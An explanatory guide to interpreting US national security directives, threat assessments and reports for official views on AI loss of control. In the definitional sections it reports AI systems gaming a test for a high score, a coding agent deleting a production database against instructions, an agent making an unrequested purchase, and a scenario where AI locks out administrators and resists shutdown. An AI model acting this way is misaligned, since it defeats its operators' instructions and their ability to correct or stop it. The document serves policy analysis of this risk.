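# How to read national security documents and exercises for official views on AI loss of control

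## What it means to take AI loss of control seriously

AI loss of control occurs when AI systems act in ways that the people responsible for them cannot direct, correct or stop. It matters to defense and intelligence agencies because they would have to help manage such a crisis and because they are using AI for targeting, cyber operations and intelligence analysis. They seldom say publicly how dangerous they think it is, so outsiders must infer their views from presidential directives, threat assessments, commissioned reports and crisis exercises, most of which officials produced for some other purpose.

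Readers draw opposite conclusions from the same national security documents. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), on how American security agencies should adopt AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read it, together with an executive order from three days earlier, as a "more cautious, custodial stance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from caution toward fast adoption, and the privacy group EPIC took a similar view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Accounts of the intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment also differ. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) treats its warning about autonomy as a warning about warfare, whereas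 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), told senators of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". By quoting such texts selectively, a writer can argue either that intelligence agencies dismiss rogue AI or that they fear it.

Some of this is politics. A good deal of it, though, comes from loose terms.

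### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Gabbard gave senators an example in which the AI tool did what its users wanted: in August 2025, unnamed "cyber actors" used it to extort government bodies, health services and religious institutions.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, mention a system that cheated on a test to get a high score, when the people running the test wanted it to do the task.

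The clearest illustration of loss of control is still a fictional scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, which Stix and colleagues discuss. In it, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and when staff pull machines offline, the system resists removal.

Misalignment and loss of control often occur together, but either can occur alone. A misaligned system may stay well under control, since a developer who catches a model cheating can retrain it. Conversely, Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction", with no misaligned aim behind it, could also cause a loss of control. News reports tend to blur this distinction. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into another company's, and Dragu (2026), in *Rogue AI Is the New Normal*, classed the incident as rogue AI. Whether it was loss of control depends on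 what the operators had asked for and whether they could have stopped the system, and readers can't infer either from the word "rogue".

Specialists disagree about where loss of control begins. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) count only cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and they urge governments to agree on a shared definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate why the wording matters with a real case, in which a coding system deleted a company's production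 database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This was loss of control on a broad reading of the European wording, but not under the Safety Report's, because people easily regained control. Two officials who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

Stix and colleagues responded by grading the outcomes. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and judged 12 concrete enough to put a price on. They then scored each scenario for severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and drew three degrees from the result:

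- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here, and so does a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without asking, after its user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, among them the infrastructure lockout.
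- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be. The other four scenarios, all of them human extinction, fall here.

Stix and colleagues classify anything below $1.4 billion in losses as deviation rather than loss of control proper. They took this threshold from the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment and adjusted it for inflation. In that assessment, the Department of Homeland Security and its partners counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion.

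Their scores run from 0 to 100 on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A $1.4 billion event scores 62, and the remaining 38 points cover a nearly 400,000-fold increase in cost. The method uses the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, a weakness its creators partly acknowledge. The chart is therefore in practice a single scale of cost, and it cannot show a disaster that is terrible but brief, or one that is mild but permanent. It also omits the gradual disempowerment of humanity, whose cost its creators considered too uncertain to estimate. The grading is still useful for reading official documents because American security officials chose the threshold at its lower end.

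### Four meanings of "control"

Security texts use "control" in at least four ways, and only one of them concerns misalignment.

In arms policy, control means that a human decides when to use a weapon. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09, and scholars at Fudan University note that Trump's NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it. Humans can lose this kind of control even when a machine is perfectly aligned. For example, an air-defense battery might fire without human approval at exactly the targets its designers specified, with no aims of its own. An officer can also have this kind of control over a misaligned AI system, approving every strike from a target list that the system has falsified.

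Procurement officials worry about whether the government or the supplier commands an AI system, and fear that a supplier could withdraw or alter a tool in the middle of an operation. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links that order to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic. A passage reproduced in Awesome Capital's blog post *Trump signs order accelerating AI in defense* (2026) requires agencies to make sure that no outside body, "commercial or otherwise", can switch off, weaken or alter the AI on which American forces depend. This rule may make the AI itself harder to control, because it excludes one of the parties best placed to switch off a model that misbehaves.

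Diplomats and export officials use "control" to mean keeping the technology from rivals and deciding who else may have it. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, foreign governments and commentators worried mainly about an American "kill switch" over model deployment, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*.

That leaves control of the AI system itself, meaning that the system stays under the direction of the people responsible for it. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), comes close to this usage when it calls for fielded systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". But the same sentence also covers accountability under the chain of command, which is about which people answer to whom. Journalists have had to guess what similar wording means. FOX 29's *Trump orders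 military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* quotes a line from the memorandum about "AI systems that respect the chain of command", while the summary printed above the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the phrase only to autonomous weapons.

Even the full phrase "loss of control" is a poor search term. Stix and colleagues found Pentagon documents that use it to mean stolen information, mishaps in air combat or an adversary seizing a nuclear weapon.

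A defense ministry might publish the sentence "We will keep our most important AI systems under reliable national control at all times." This could refer to several dangers. A reader who worries about rogue AI would see an admission that a system might escape, but the official who drafted it may have meant that a foreign supplier could switch the software off. The sentence could equally refer to a rival stealing the system or a weapon firing without orders. To tell which is meant, it helps to ask what event would break the promise and which office has to prevent it. The sentence is about the AI if that job goes to engineers who test whether a system obeys a command to stop, and about suppliers if it goes to contract lawyers.

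### Five levels of commitment

Once a passage clearly concerns the AI system itself, the next step is to establish how much the institution has committed to addressing the risk. The scale below ranks that commitment, from a passing phrase to a sacrifice. All the examples come from one imaginary ministry.

| Level | What officials do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mention human control | The defense strategy includes the line "people will always remain in charge of AI" |
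| 2 | Name the AI system as a source of danger | A threat report warns that an AI agent could hide its actions from operators or resist shutdown |
| 3 | Task an office | The minister gives the test directorate 120 days to report on whether the ministry's agents obey commands to stop |
| 4 | Provide money and staff | The directorate receives 40 posts and $60 million a year for shutdown tests |
| 5 | Give up something valued | The ministry delays for a year a logistics agent that commanders want, because it ignored a command to stop in one trial |

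A tasking, at level 3, is a passage that gives a named office a job, usually with a deadline. It counts for more than a warning because someone is now accountable for the result. Level 5 is a costly action, in which an institution gives up something it wants. Institutions rarely do that for appearances, but the action counts only if the reason for it is concern about AI loss of control. A government that cancels a contract for a useful model because the supplier restricts its use has given up something it wants, but it did so to control its suppliers, so the cancellation doesn't qualify.

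The levels need not come in order. For example, an office can pay for shutdown tests as routine reliability work even if no threat report has ever named AI as a danger. Officials may also believe in the risk despite a low grade, because budgets may be secret or because they may see no useful way to prevent what they fear.

### Three questions about belief

Whether officials take loss of control seriously involves three questions: whether they think it is possible, whether they think it is likely within the period they plan for, and whether they rank it above other threats. An official can think loss of control is possible without thinking it likely in that period or ranking it above other threats.

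Much of the public discussion is about whether AI loss of control is possible. The Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reports that researchers and experts find it increasingly plausible that AI could break away to follow its own agenda. Readers can learn little from this about what an agency expects to face in the coming months.

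How likely a threat is depends on the period considered. In the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) states that it concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". An analyst who expected serious trouble from AI in 2030 could therefore justify leaving it out. But the one-year focus only partly justifies the omission, because ODNI looks ahead to 2035 when it discusses Iranian missiles. Intelligence agencies also have a method, called indications and warning, for tracking threats that have not yet arrived. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts this method to AI with six levels, from no observed signs to a collapse of control mechanisms with harm at scale. A probability is harder to use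 without a date. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey finding on humans losing control of AI, and a 10% chance by 2028 would call for very different plans from a 10% chance this century.

Ranking threats also requires weighing the size of the harm, which depends on the degree of loss of control. ODNI estimates that North Korea takes at least $1 billion a year through cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime. Stix and colleagues' least costly scenario would cost about $30 billion. An official who gave it a 1% chance in the coming year would calculate an expected loss of $300 million, and could reasonably rank North Korean theft higher. But Stix and colleagues price extinction at about $550 trillion, so even a one in 100,000 chance of it gives an expected loss of $5.5 billion. Agencies do not rank threats by multiplying dollars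 in this way, and many people would object to pricing extinction at all. Still, the arithmetic shows how two officials with similar views of the odds can set opposite priorities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use the same logic to argue that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

### Whose beliefs

The national security establishment consists of a government's defense, intelligence, foreign affairs and homeland security bodies, and the staff who coordinate them for its leader. For the United States, the list of addressees on the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is a fair guide. It includes the secretaries of State, War, Energy and Homeland Security, the heads of national intelligence, the CIA and the FBI, the national cyber director, and the president's advisers on national security, homeland security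 and technology. The list also includes the directors of the federal budget and personnel offices. Those two offices handle money and hiring, so they matter mostly at level 4, and their views on AI are not evidence of what security professionals think.

Legislators and AI company staff are not part of the establishment, however well informed they are. The word "policymakers" easily obscures this distinction. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report their expert working group's view that policymakers lack general awareness of what loss of control is. A paragraph later, they cite a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate loss-of-control scenarios, and conclude that policymakers now see "a genuine national security concern". The bill is good evidence of its sponsors' views but not of the Department of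 Energy's, because being named in a bill doesn't mean the department asked for the job.

Former officials are a harder case because they know the institutions but no longer represent them. Serving officials often speak for someone other than themselves. Before Gabbard told senators about machines that might act against American interests, she said she was presenting the intelligence community's assessment, "not my personal views or opinions".

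## What a text written by many offices can reveal about belief

Gabbard told senators that she was not giving them her own views, and an official text on AI may not match anyone's views exactly either. It usually passes through many offices before anyone signs it, and each of them can change it. The text can still be evidence of what officials believe, but how strong that evidence is depends on how each passage got there and what else could explain the wording.

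### From first draft to signature

One of the few detailed accounts of the process comes from Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025 as an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *What It's Like to Work at the White House*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional the month after he left, Ball recalls producing a first draft in about two weeks. Writing it was easier than getting it through clearance, the review in which other offices amend and approve a draft before its release.

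Ball said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that by late April the draft was already about 75% the same as the published plan. He spent the next two and a half months working through it with the agencies. Fearing leaks and delay, he sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it and asked it to clear only the relevant actions. The Commerce Department was named so often that it saw nearly the whole plan. White House offices got the full text about a month before publication, and the agencies got it at the very last minute. When their requests conflicted, whoever "holds the pen" decided, and for most of the process that was Ball. On July 23 the president announced the plan and signed the accompanying executive orders. A sentence in the plan could therefore carry the president's authority even though most agencies had no say in it.

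The people who clear texts have little time for them. Ball describes a request to approve a State Department official's speech within two hours that arrived with questions about unspent funds, visiting delegations and a briefing the next morning. New staff might have 20 or 30 minutes for such a request on their first day, but by the end of the first month, he writes, they have five if they are lucky. A reviewer with so little time will probably look for anything that could hurt their own office and leave the rest alone. A bland line about human control easily passes this kind of review, even if nobody believes it or has thought about it, as long as nobody objects.

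An invented example shows how several offices can weaken a strong warning. Engineers at a defense ministry write: "AI agents may escape human control, and our present safeguards would not stop them." The procurement office has just bought such agents, so it deletes the second half. The lawyers replace "escape" with "pose challenges for". The foreign affairs staff, who are thinking about a rival power, add a reference to adversaries. The minister signs this version: "AI agents, including those of our adversaries, may pose challenges for human control." One office was alarmed and the others edited the sentence for other reasons, but an outsider might conclude that the whole ministry is mildly concerned about rogue AI.

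### Bargaining over words

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), gives the classic account of why government decisions come out this way. People usually explain a government's actions as they would a person's, by looking for the goal they serve. Allison offered two alternatives. One treats government actions as the routine output of large organizations. The other, bureaucratic politics, treats them as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different jobs, which is often "distinct from what anyone intended". Allison saw this bargaining even in small things such as the wording of a cable, over which junior officials in several departments may haggle.

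Allison quotes a saying that "where you stand depends on where you sit". In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, an admiral and the secretary of the Air Force took predictable sides. The admiral called the aircraft a bad gamble with national security, while the secretary argued that it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach. This is why a passage in an AI document that goes against its author's institutional interest is better evidence of belief than one that serves it. A test office that warns of untested AI may be sincere, but the warning also supports its case for more work. The same warning from the office that buys the systems would be harder to attribute to self-interest.

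Bargaining also makes texts vague. Allison argued that an official who needs broad support for a decision must often blur it, because "different people must agree with slightly different things for quite different reasons". The officials who carry out the decision want it to be clear. So a preamble is usually a poor guide to belief, and a tasking is usually better.

Sometimes a single word distorts a decision. During the Cuban missile crisis, Air Force planners ruled out a limited strike because they had classified the Soviet missiles as "mobile". Allison wrote that the missiles were mobile "in the sense that small houses are mobile". Civilian experts did not check until the second week, when they found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days.

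A text that several agencies approved unanimously may contradict what the head of one of them believed. In September 1962, weeks before the Cuban missile crisis, the heads of American intelligence unanimously approved an estimate that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, was convinced that it was doing so, but he was away on his honeymoon. President Kennedy had publicly denied that the missiles were there. McCone's deputy, who also knew that Kennedy had received the idea coldly, hesitated to pass McCone's telegrams to other agencies.

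On October 4 the committee that approved spy flights agreed to send a U-2 over western Cuba, despite a real fear of losing the plane. By Allison's account, this decision in effect overturned the estimate, though nobody formally reopened it. The flight did not take place until ten days later, partly because the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly. Actions, like documents, result from bargaining, so a slow response is weak evidence that officials doubt a danger.

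In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined all three of Allison's models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The argument here requires only that several offices shape a text and want different things from it. Allison's own doubt about documents is a more serious problem. He conceded that accurate accounts of the bargaining are rare and that what documents preserve "tends to obscure as much as to enlighten". He quotes an expert who, if forced to choose, would throw away the documents and keep a few late, partial interviews with participants. Outsiders have no such interviews for most AI policy texts, so Ball's account is valuable, and readers of other texts have to guess who objected to what.

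### Signals and indices

The decision to risk a U-2 was better evidence than the estimate because officials had little reason to take that risk for show. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, drew the general distinction between signals and indices in 1970. Signals are statements that an actor can easily make whatever it intends. Indices are features of its behavior that it can't fake without too much sacrifice, or that are too integral to its make-up to fake. Snyder writes in *Robert Jervis* that scholars now commonly call the two "cheap talk" and "costly signals".

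Jervis was writing about rival states, but his distinction between signals and indices also applies to the five levels of commitment. Promises of human control (level 1) and warnings about AI systems (level 2) are mostly signals. An action that requires a sacrifice (level 5) comes close to an index. Taskings and budgets fall in between, because a minister can set a deadline and then ignore it, and officials can relabel existing spending as AI safety.

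Snyder notes that Jervis also studied how actors manipulate indices. A ministry that knows outsiders watch for delayed systems can announce that it is holding one back for safety when the software was going to be late anyway. Conversely, statements that take no resources to make sometimes carry information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) models negotiations in which making such a threat may sour relations well beyond the issue at hand. That risk can discourage less determined states from bluffing, so the other side can learn something from the threat.

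A reader of AI documents should ask what the author stood to lose. An official who warns about rogue AI while the president is urging agencies to adopt AI faster may lose influence or a job, but one who promises human control doesn't take that risk.

### Can an institution believe anything?

Saying that a ministry is faking a belief assumes that a ministry can have beliefs. In *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew points out that "Russia believed" can refer to most Russians in a claim about Rasputin in 1916, and to a few diplomats in a claim about the peace talks with Germany a year later. Speakers also leave open what share of the group has to agree. Pettigrew thinks such talk does more harm than good, and he recommends that people stop ascribing beliefs to groups at all.

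Some of these claims about what a group believes don't summarize its members' opinions. Pettigrew imagines a jury whose members all privately think the defendant is guilty because of evidence that the judge has ruled inadmissible. They set that evidence aside, as the rules require, and acquit. In one sense the jury believes that the defendant is innocent, though no juror does. Similarly, because the annual threat assessment focuses on the coming year, intelligence analysts can have to set aside what they believe about later risks.

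Oxford University Press (2014) published a more troubling case on its blog, lightly fictionalized from a real one. The directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly adopt the opposite view as the company's official position and advertise it. On the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory, a group believes what its members openly agree to accept together, so the company would sincerely believe its own advertisements. Most people would call those advertisements lies, which is a good reason not to treat an official position as a belief.

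A more recent and stricter theory, from Shokri's *Group Belief* (2025), requires that a sufficient majority of members believe the claim in the light of the group's own considerations, and also believe that most of the others do. This describes a well-run analytical agency quite well, but an outsider with only the published text cannot check either condition.

An institution can also be said to believe something because it acts as if it were true. Pettigrew's example is a university that pays and promotes women as if their work were worth less, although nobody there thinks so. A ministry that routinely runs shutdown tests could likewise appear to fear loss of control, even if none of its officials do.

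A narrower claim is therefore safer than "the ministry believes." A reader can say that certain officials hold the view, that the ministry's procedures produced it, or that the ministry's conduct makes most sense if the view is true. A signed text directly proves only the second. Working out what officials themselves think takes further inference, and the steps are less obvious than they look.

### Three offices and a missing conclusion

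Even if every office were frank, combining their opinions could produce a misleading text. Suppose three offices are writing a joint assessment. Office A accepts that AI systems able to resist human control are coming, and that present safeguards would fail against them. Office B accepts only the first claim, and office C only the second. Anyone who accepts both should conclude that, with present safeguards, loss of control is coming.

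| | Such systems are coming | Safeguards would fail | Loss of control is coming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Office B | Yes | No | No |
| Office C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

When three people vote on an argument, each premise can win two votes even though only one of them accepts the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Their first example is a court of three judges hearing a contract case. Two judges find that there was a valid contract, and a different pair find that the defendant's behavior would breach one, but only one judge thinks him liable.

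The three offices' procedure determines what they publish. If they vote on each premise, the assessment will include both, and an attentive reader will draw a conclusion that two of the offices reject. If they vote only on the conclusion, the assessment will omit or deny it, and the reader won't learn that a majority accepted each premise. Clearance often works more like a unanimity rule, because any office can object. Under that rule the offices also drop both premises, so the assessment contains nothing on the subject, even though every office accepted at least one of the two alarming claims.

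List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot solve the problem in general. If a procedure accepts any combination of rational individual views, counts all members equally, and treats all propositions alike, it cannot guarantee group judgments that are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted). A group therefore has to relax at least one of these requirements. For example, it can let one person decide, which sacrifices equality, or settle the premises first and let the conclusion follow, which treats some propositions differently from others.

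A text written by many offices can also leave questions unanswered. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* propositions will stay consistent if it adopts only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. The three offices are voting on three propositions, so each proposition needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which means all three offices must support it.

The dilemma arises because B and C doubt different premises. If C rejected both, the offices could be ranked from most to least alarmed, and majority voting would give the coherent answer that such systems are coming but safeguards would hold. So the more the objections within a government vary, the less its joint texts reveal about any one office.

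Real drafting combines these procedures. In Ball's case, agencies cleared separate items and he decided how to combine them. A similar problem can develop over time if an agency publishes a forecast of capable AI agents in January and an unfavorable review of its safeguards in June but never connects the two.

Offices also act on what they expect other offices to do. The philosopher Lars Moen argues that List and Pettit don't fully appreciate the implications of strategic interaction between group members. For example, if the conclusion will follow automatically from the premises, office B can block it by voting against the first premise, even though it believes that premise. The published text would then understate how many offices expect such systems.

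A reader who finds both premises in a document should therefore hesitate to attribute the conclusion to the institution. But a missing conclusion doesn't mean that every office rejected it, since one of them may have argued for it and been overruled.

### What publication removes

Officials often edit a text again before releasing it to the public, and outsiders can rarely compare the two versions. One exception is the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons, a type of document meant to give the intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. After the invasion of Iraq, a Senate committee compared the classified estimate with its unclassified version, known as the white paper.

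In the classified version, analysts wrote "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas, sarin and other chemical agents. In the white paper, according to Global Policy Forum, this became "Baghdad has begun renewed production". The editors also removed an admission that the analysts had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used the full sentence containing that admission as a heading in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). In that sentence, the admission introduces an estimate that Saddam Hussein probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500.

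The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that the white paper also left out important dissents about Iraq's capabilities and, in one place, contained threatening language that was not in the classified text. The committee concluded that the agencies had "misrepresented their judgments to the public" by cutting the caveats. The National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified records, likewise wrote of the CIA "misleading the public". The cuts were especially damaging for anyone trying to work out what officials believed, because they removed the evidence of how sure the analysts were and who disagreed.

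Reading the classified estimate would have helped only partly. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, notes that the committee found the estimate's main judgments either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. The classified text had plenty of caveats, but the agencies still had not adequately explained their uncertainty. The estimate may have reported sincere conclusions that went beyond the evidence, whereas the white paper misreported what analysts had concluded.

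To establish this much, the committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and read over 30,000 pages on top of the roughly 15,000 the agencies had first supplied. Even then, the White House refused to hand over the president's relevant daily intelligence briefs, so the committee could not fully determine what policymakers had received. A member of the public who reads an unclassified page about AI is in a far weaker position to judge what officials believe.

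In 2002 the editing made a danger look more certain than analysts thought it was. With AI, editing could either overstate or understate the danger. An editor might turn "we judge that AI agents could evade oversight" into a flat statement of fact, or delete the sentence because it reveals a weakness in American systems. Editing might also remove a dissent from an office that was more worried than the rest. So readers can infer little about how confident officials are from a confident public sentence, and the lack of a published dissent is poor evidence that officials agree.

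### Weighing a passage in numbers

Readers can make these judgments more disciplined by putting rough numbers on them. The rule for updating an opinion is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds a reader gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change the reader's odds.

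One hypothesis is that most senior officials in a ministry think AI loss of control is likely within ten years. A reader who initially gives this hypothesis a 50% probability has prior odds of 1 to 1. The percentages in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| Evidence | Probability if they think so | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
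| A stock phrase about human control | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Silence about loss of control in a report on the coming year | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| A costly action | 20% | 4% | 5 | 83% |

The stock phrase raises the odds that a ministry is worried from even to 2 to 1, a probability of two-thirds. The costly action is much stronger evidence because, although most worried ministries would not take it, an unworried ministry would almost never do so. Its absence is weak evidence. On these figures, a worried ministry fails to act 80% of the time and an unworried one 96%, so a reader who sees no costly action should lower the probability of worry only from 50% to about 45%. People who argue that officials would already have halted AI projects if they were truly afraid put too much weight on the absence of action.

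The report's silence on AI loss of control is weak evidence of what officials believe, because the report looks only one year ahead and the hypothesis concerns the next ten. Silence in a ten-year forecast would be stronger evidence. If worried officials would omit the subject 30% of the time and unworried officials 90% of the time, its absence would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that officials are worried from 50% to 25%.

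The most likely mistake is to neglect the column for officials who are not worried. Readers can easily forget that an unworried ministry might also write about human control, to reassure Parliament. They can check for this by looking at how the ministry writes about technologies that nobody expects to get out of control. If similar phrases appear there half the time, the 30% in the table should be nearer 50%, and the phrase then raises the estimate only to about 55%.

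Readers who agree on every figure in the table can still reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. After learning of the costly action, a sceptic who started at 10% should move to about 36%, while someone who started at even odds should move to about 83%.

The arithmetic goes most badly wrong when a phrase is repeated. Suppose the stock phrase appears in five documents. If five offices chose it independently, the reader can double the odds five times, from even to 32 to 1, or 97%. If four of the offices copied it from the first, the reader has only one piece of evidence, and the estimate stays at 67%.

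This kind of copying is common enough to worry about. Ball told Statecraft that agencies had begun justifying their own initiatives by writing "As the Action Plan says", and that companies were doing the same. He was pleased, because he had wanted the plan to be a rallying cry. But a reader who treats each of these documents as separate evidence of belief would mostly be counting Ball's draft repeatedly.

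A copied phrase can still be some evidence of what an office believes if the office was free to leave it out. If each of the four copies had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, together they would raise the estimate from 67% to about 75%, still far below 97%. To find copies, a reader can search for an unusual run of words, sort the documents that contain it by date, and check whether later authors were ordered to use it. Opinions may not be independent even when the wording differs, for example if one organizer picked all the players in a crisis exercise.

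### Questions to ask before choosing the numbers

1. Who is the author of the passage, and does it serve or hurt that office's interests?
2. Which audience was the author addressing, and did it need reassurance, a warning or an instruction?
3. Did the author's mandate require a statement about loss of control, or leave no room for one?
4. What time horizon does the text cover, and does it match the hypothesis?
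5. Does the same wording appear in an earlier document?
6. What was cut, and does a draft, a dissent or a classified version survive to show it?

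## Reading presidential orders and national security memoranda

Presidential directives suit these questions well because a new one often amends or cancels an older one, and both are usually public. Between October 2023 and June 2026, Presidents Biden and Trump issued six directives that bear on AI loss of control, and Trump's White House also published the AI Action Plan.

The comparison works best one clause at a time. A reader can note each clause's verb, responsible office, deadline and any definition it relies on, then look for the matching clause in the next text. The neighboring clauses help show whether an omission was deliberate. If a president keeps most of a list but drops one item, the omission was probably a choice, whereas the loss of that item means little if he scraps the whole list.

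### The 2023 order and the evasion of human control

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained AI model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to be good at them (Federal Register, 2023). It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

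This passage comes closer than any other in these directives to naming the AI system as a source of danger, which is level 2 on the scale of commitment, but it doesn't specify who does the evading. The wording would cover a model that hid its own actions from its operators, but also one that helped a trader hide illegal deals from a regulator, which is misuse. The next sentence of the definition supports the misuse reading, because it concerns safeguards that stop "users" from exploiting unsafe capabilities. But "human control" would be an odd name for a regulator's supervision of a trader, so the more natural reading is that the AI itself does the evading, though the misuse reading remains possible.

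The clause also had less practical effect than its prominence suggests. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring companies to report on their training plans, their protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of their safety tests. But until Commerce set its own criteria, it was to select models by the computing power used to train them, with a general threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so nobody had to judge whether a model could evade control.

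Companies did have to report on one related danger, "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". It was one of four subjects on which each company had to report any tests it had run. This requirement was to apply only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce, wrote guidance for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Biden's examples for NIST's longer-term work on measuring harmful capabilities were cybersecurity and biosecurity. He told the Energy Department to build tools for testing nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats, and again did not mention evasion.

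### Who had to test for autonomy under NSM-25

Biden's next directive, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, was for the security agencies. He signed it on October 24, 2024. A search of it for "loss of control" finds nothing. A search for "autonom" finds four passages, but two only name a diplomatic declaration on military AI. The other two are taskings, and following their subject through the rest of the memorandum turns up two more taskings.

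| What NSM-25 required | Who had to do it | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release, covering "system autonomy" among other risks | AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department | No deadline |
| Seek to test at least two frontier models, including for the ability to "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and to automate the development of other dangerous models | AI Safety Institute | 180 days (April 22, 2025) |
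| Report the findings of its safety assessments to the president | AI Safety Institute | 270 days (July 21, 2025), then yearly |
| Prioritize research on AI safety, which by definition included the "unintended behavior of AI models" | Eight agencies, including the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ODNI | No deadline |

"Malicious" in the second row is ambiguous in the same way as "evasion". If a criminal told an AI agent to attack a hospital and then left it to work alone, the agent would be acting maliciously and autonomously while doing what its user wanted. A test of this ability would measure something that loss of control requires, but not whether the model has aims of its own.

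Biden assigned the security agencies the classified tests, which covered cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological threats. The NSA, for instance, had 120 days to develop tests of how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up cyberattacks. Biden assigned testing for autonomy to a civilian institute that worked on unclassified material and depended on companies' cooperation. The text is consistent with two explanations for this split. The security agencies may not have thought autonomy was their problem, or the split may simply reflect that testers need secrets to judge a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, but not to see whether it can copy itself.

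Biden also listed nine risks that agency heads had to watch for in their own use of AI, ranging from privacy harms and discrimination to poor performance and manipulation by foreign rivals. The list included physical safety, as "unintended risks to human life or property", but not AI systems that evade their operators. The AI Safety Institute could not address that risk, because Biden excluded systems that agencies were considering for national security work from its remit. The government therefore planned to test commercial models for autonomy before their public release, but did not specifically require the same test before an intelligence agency used one.

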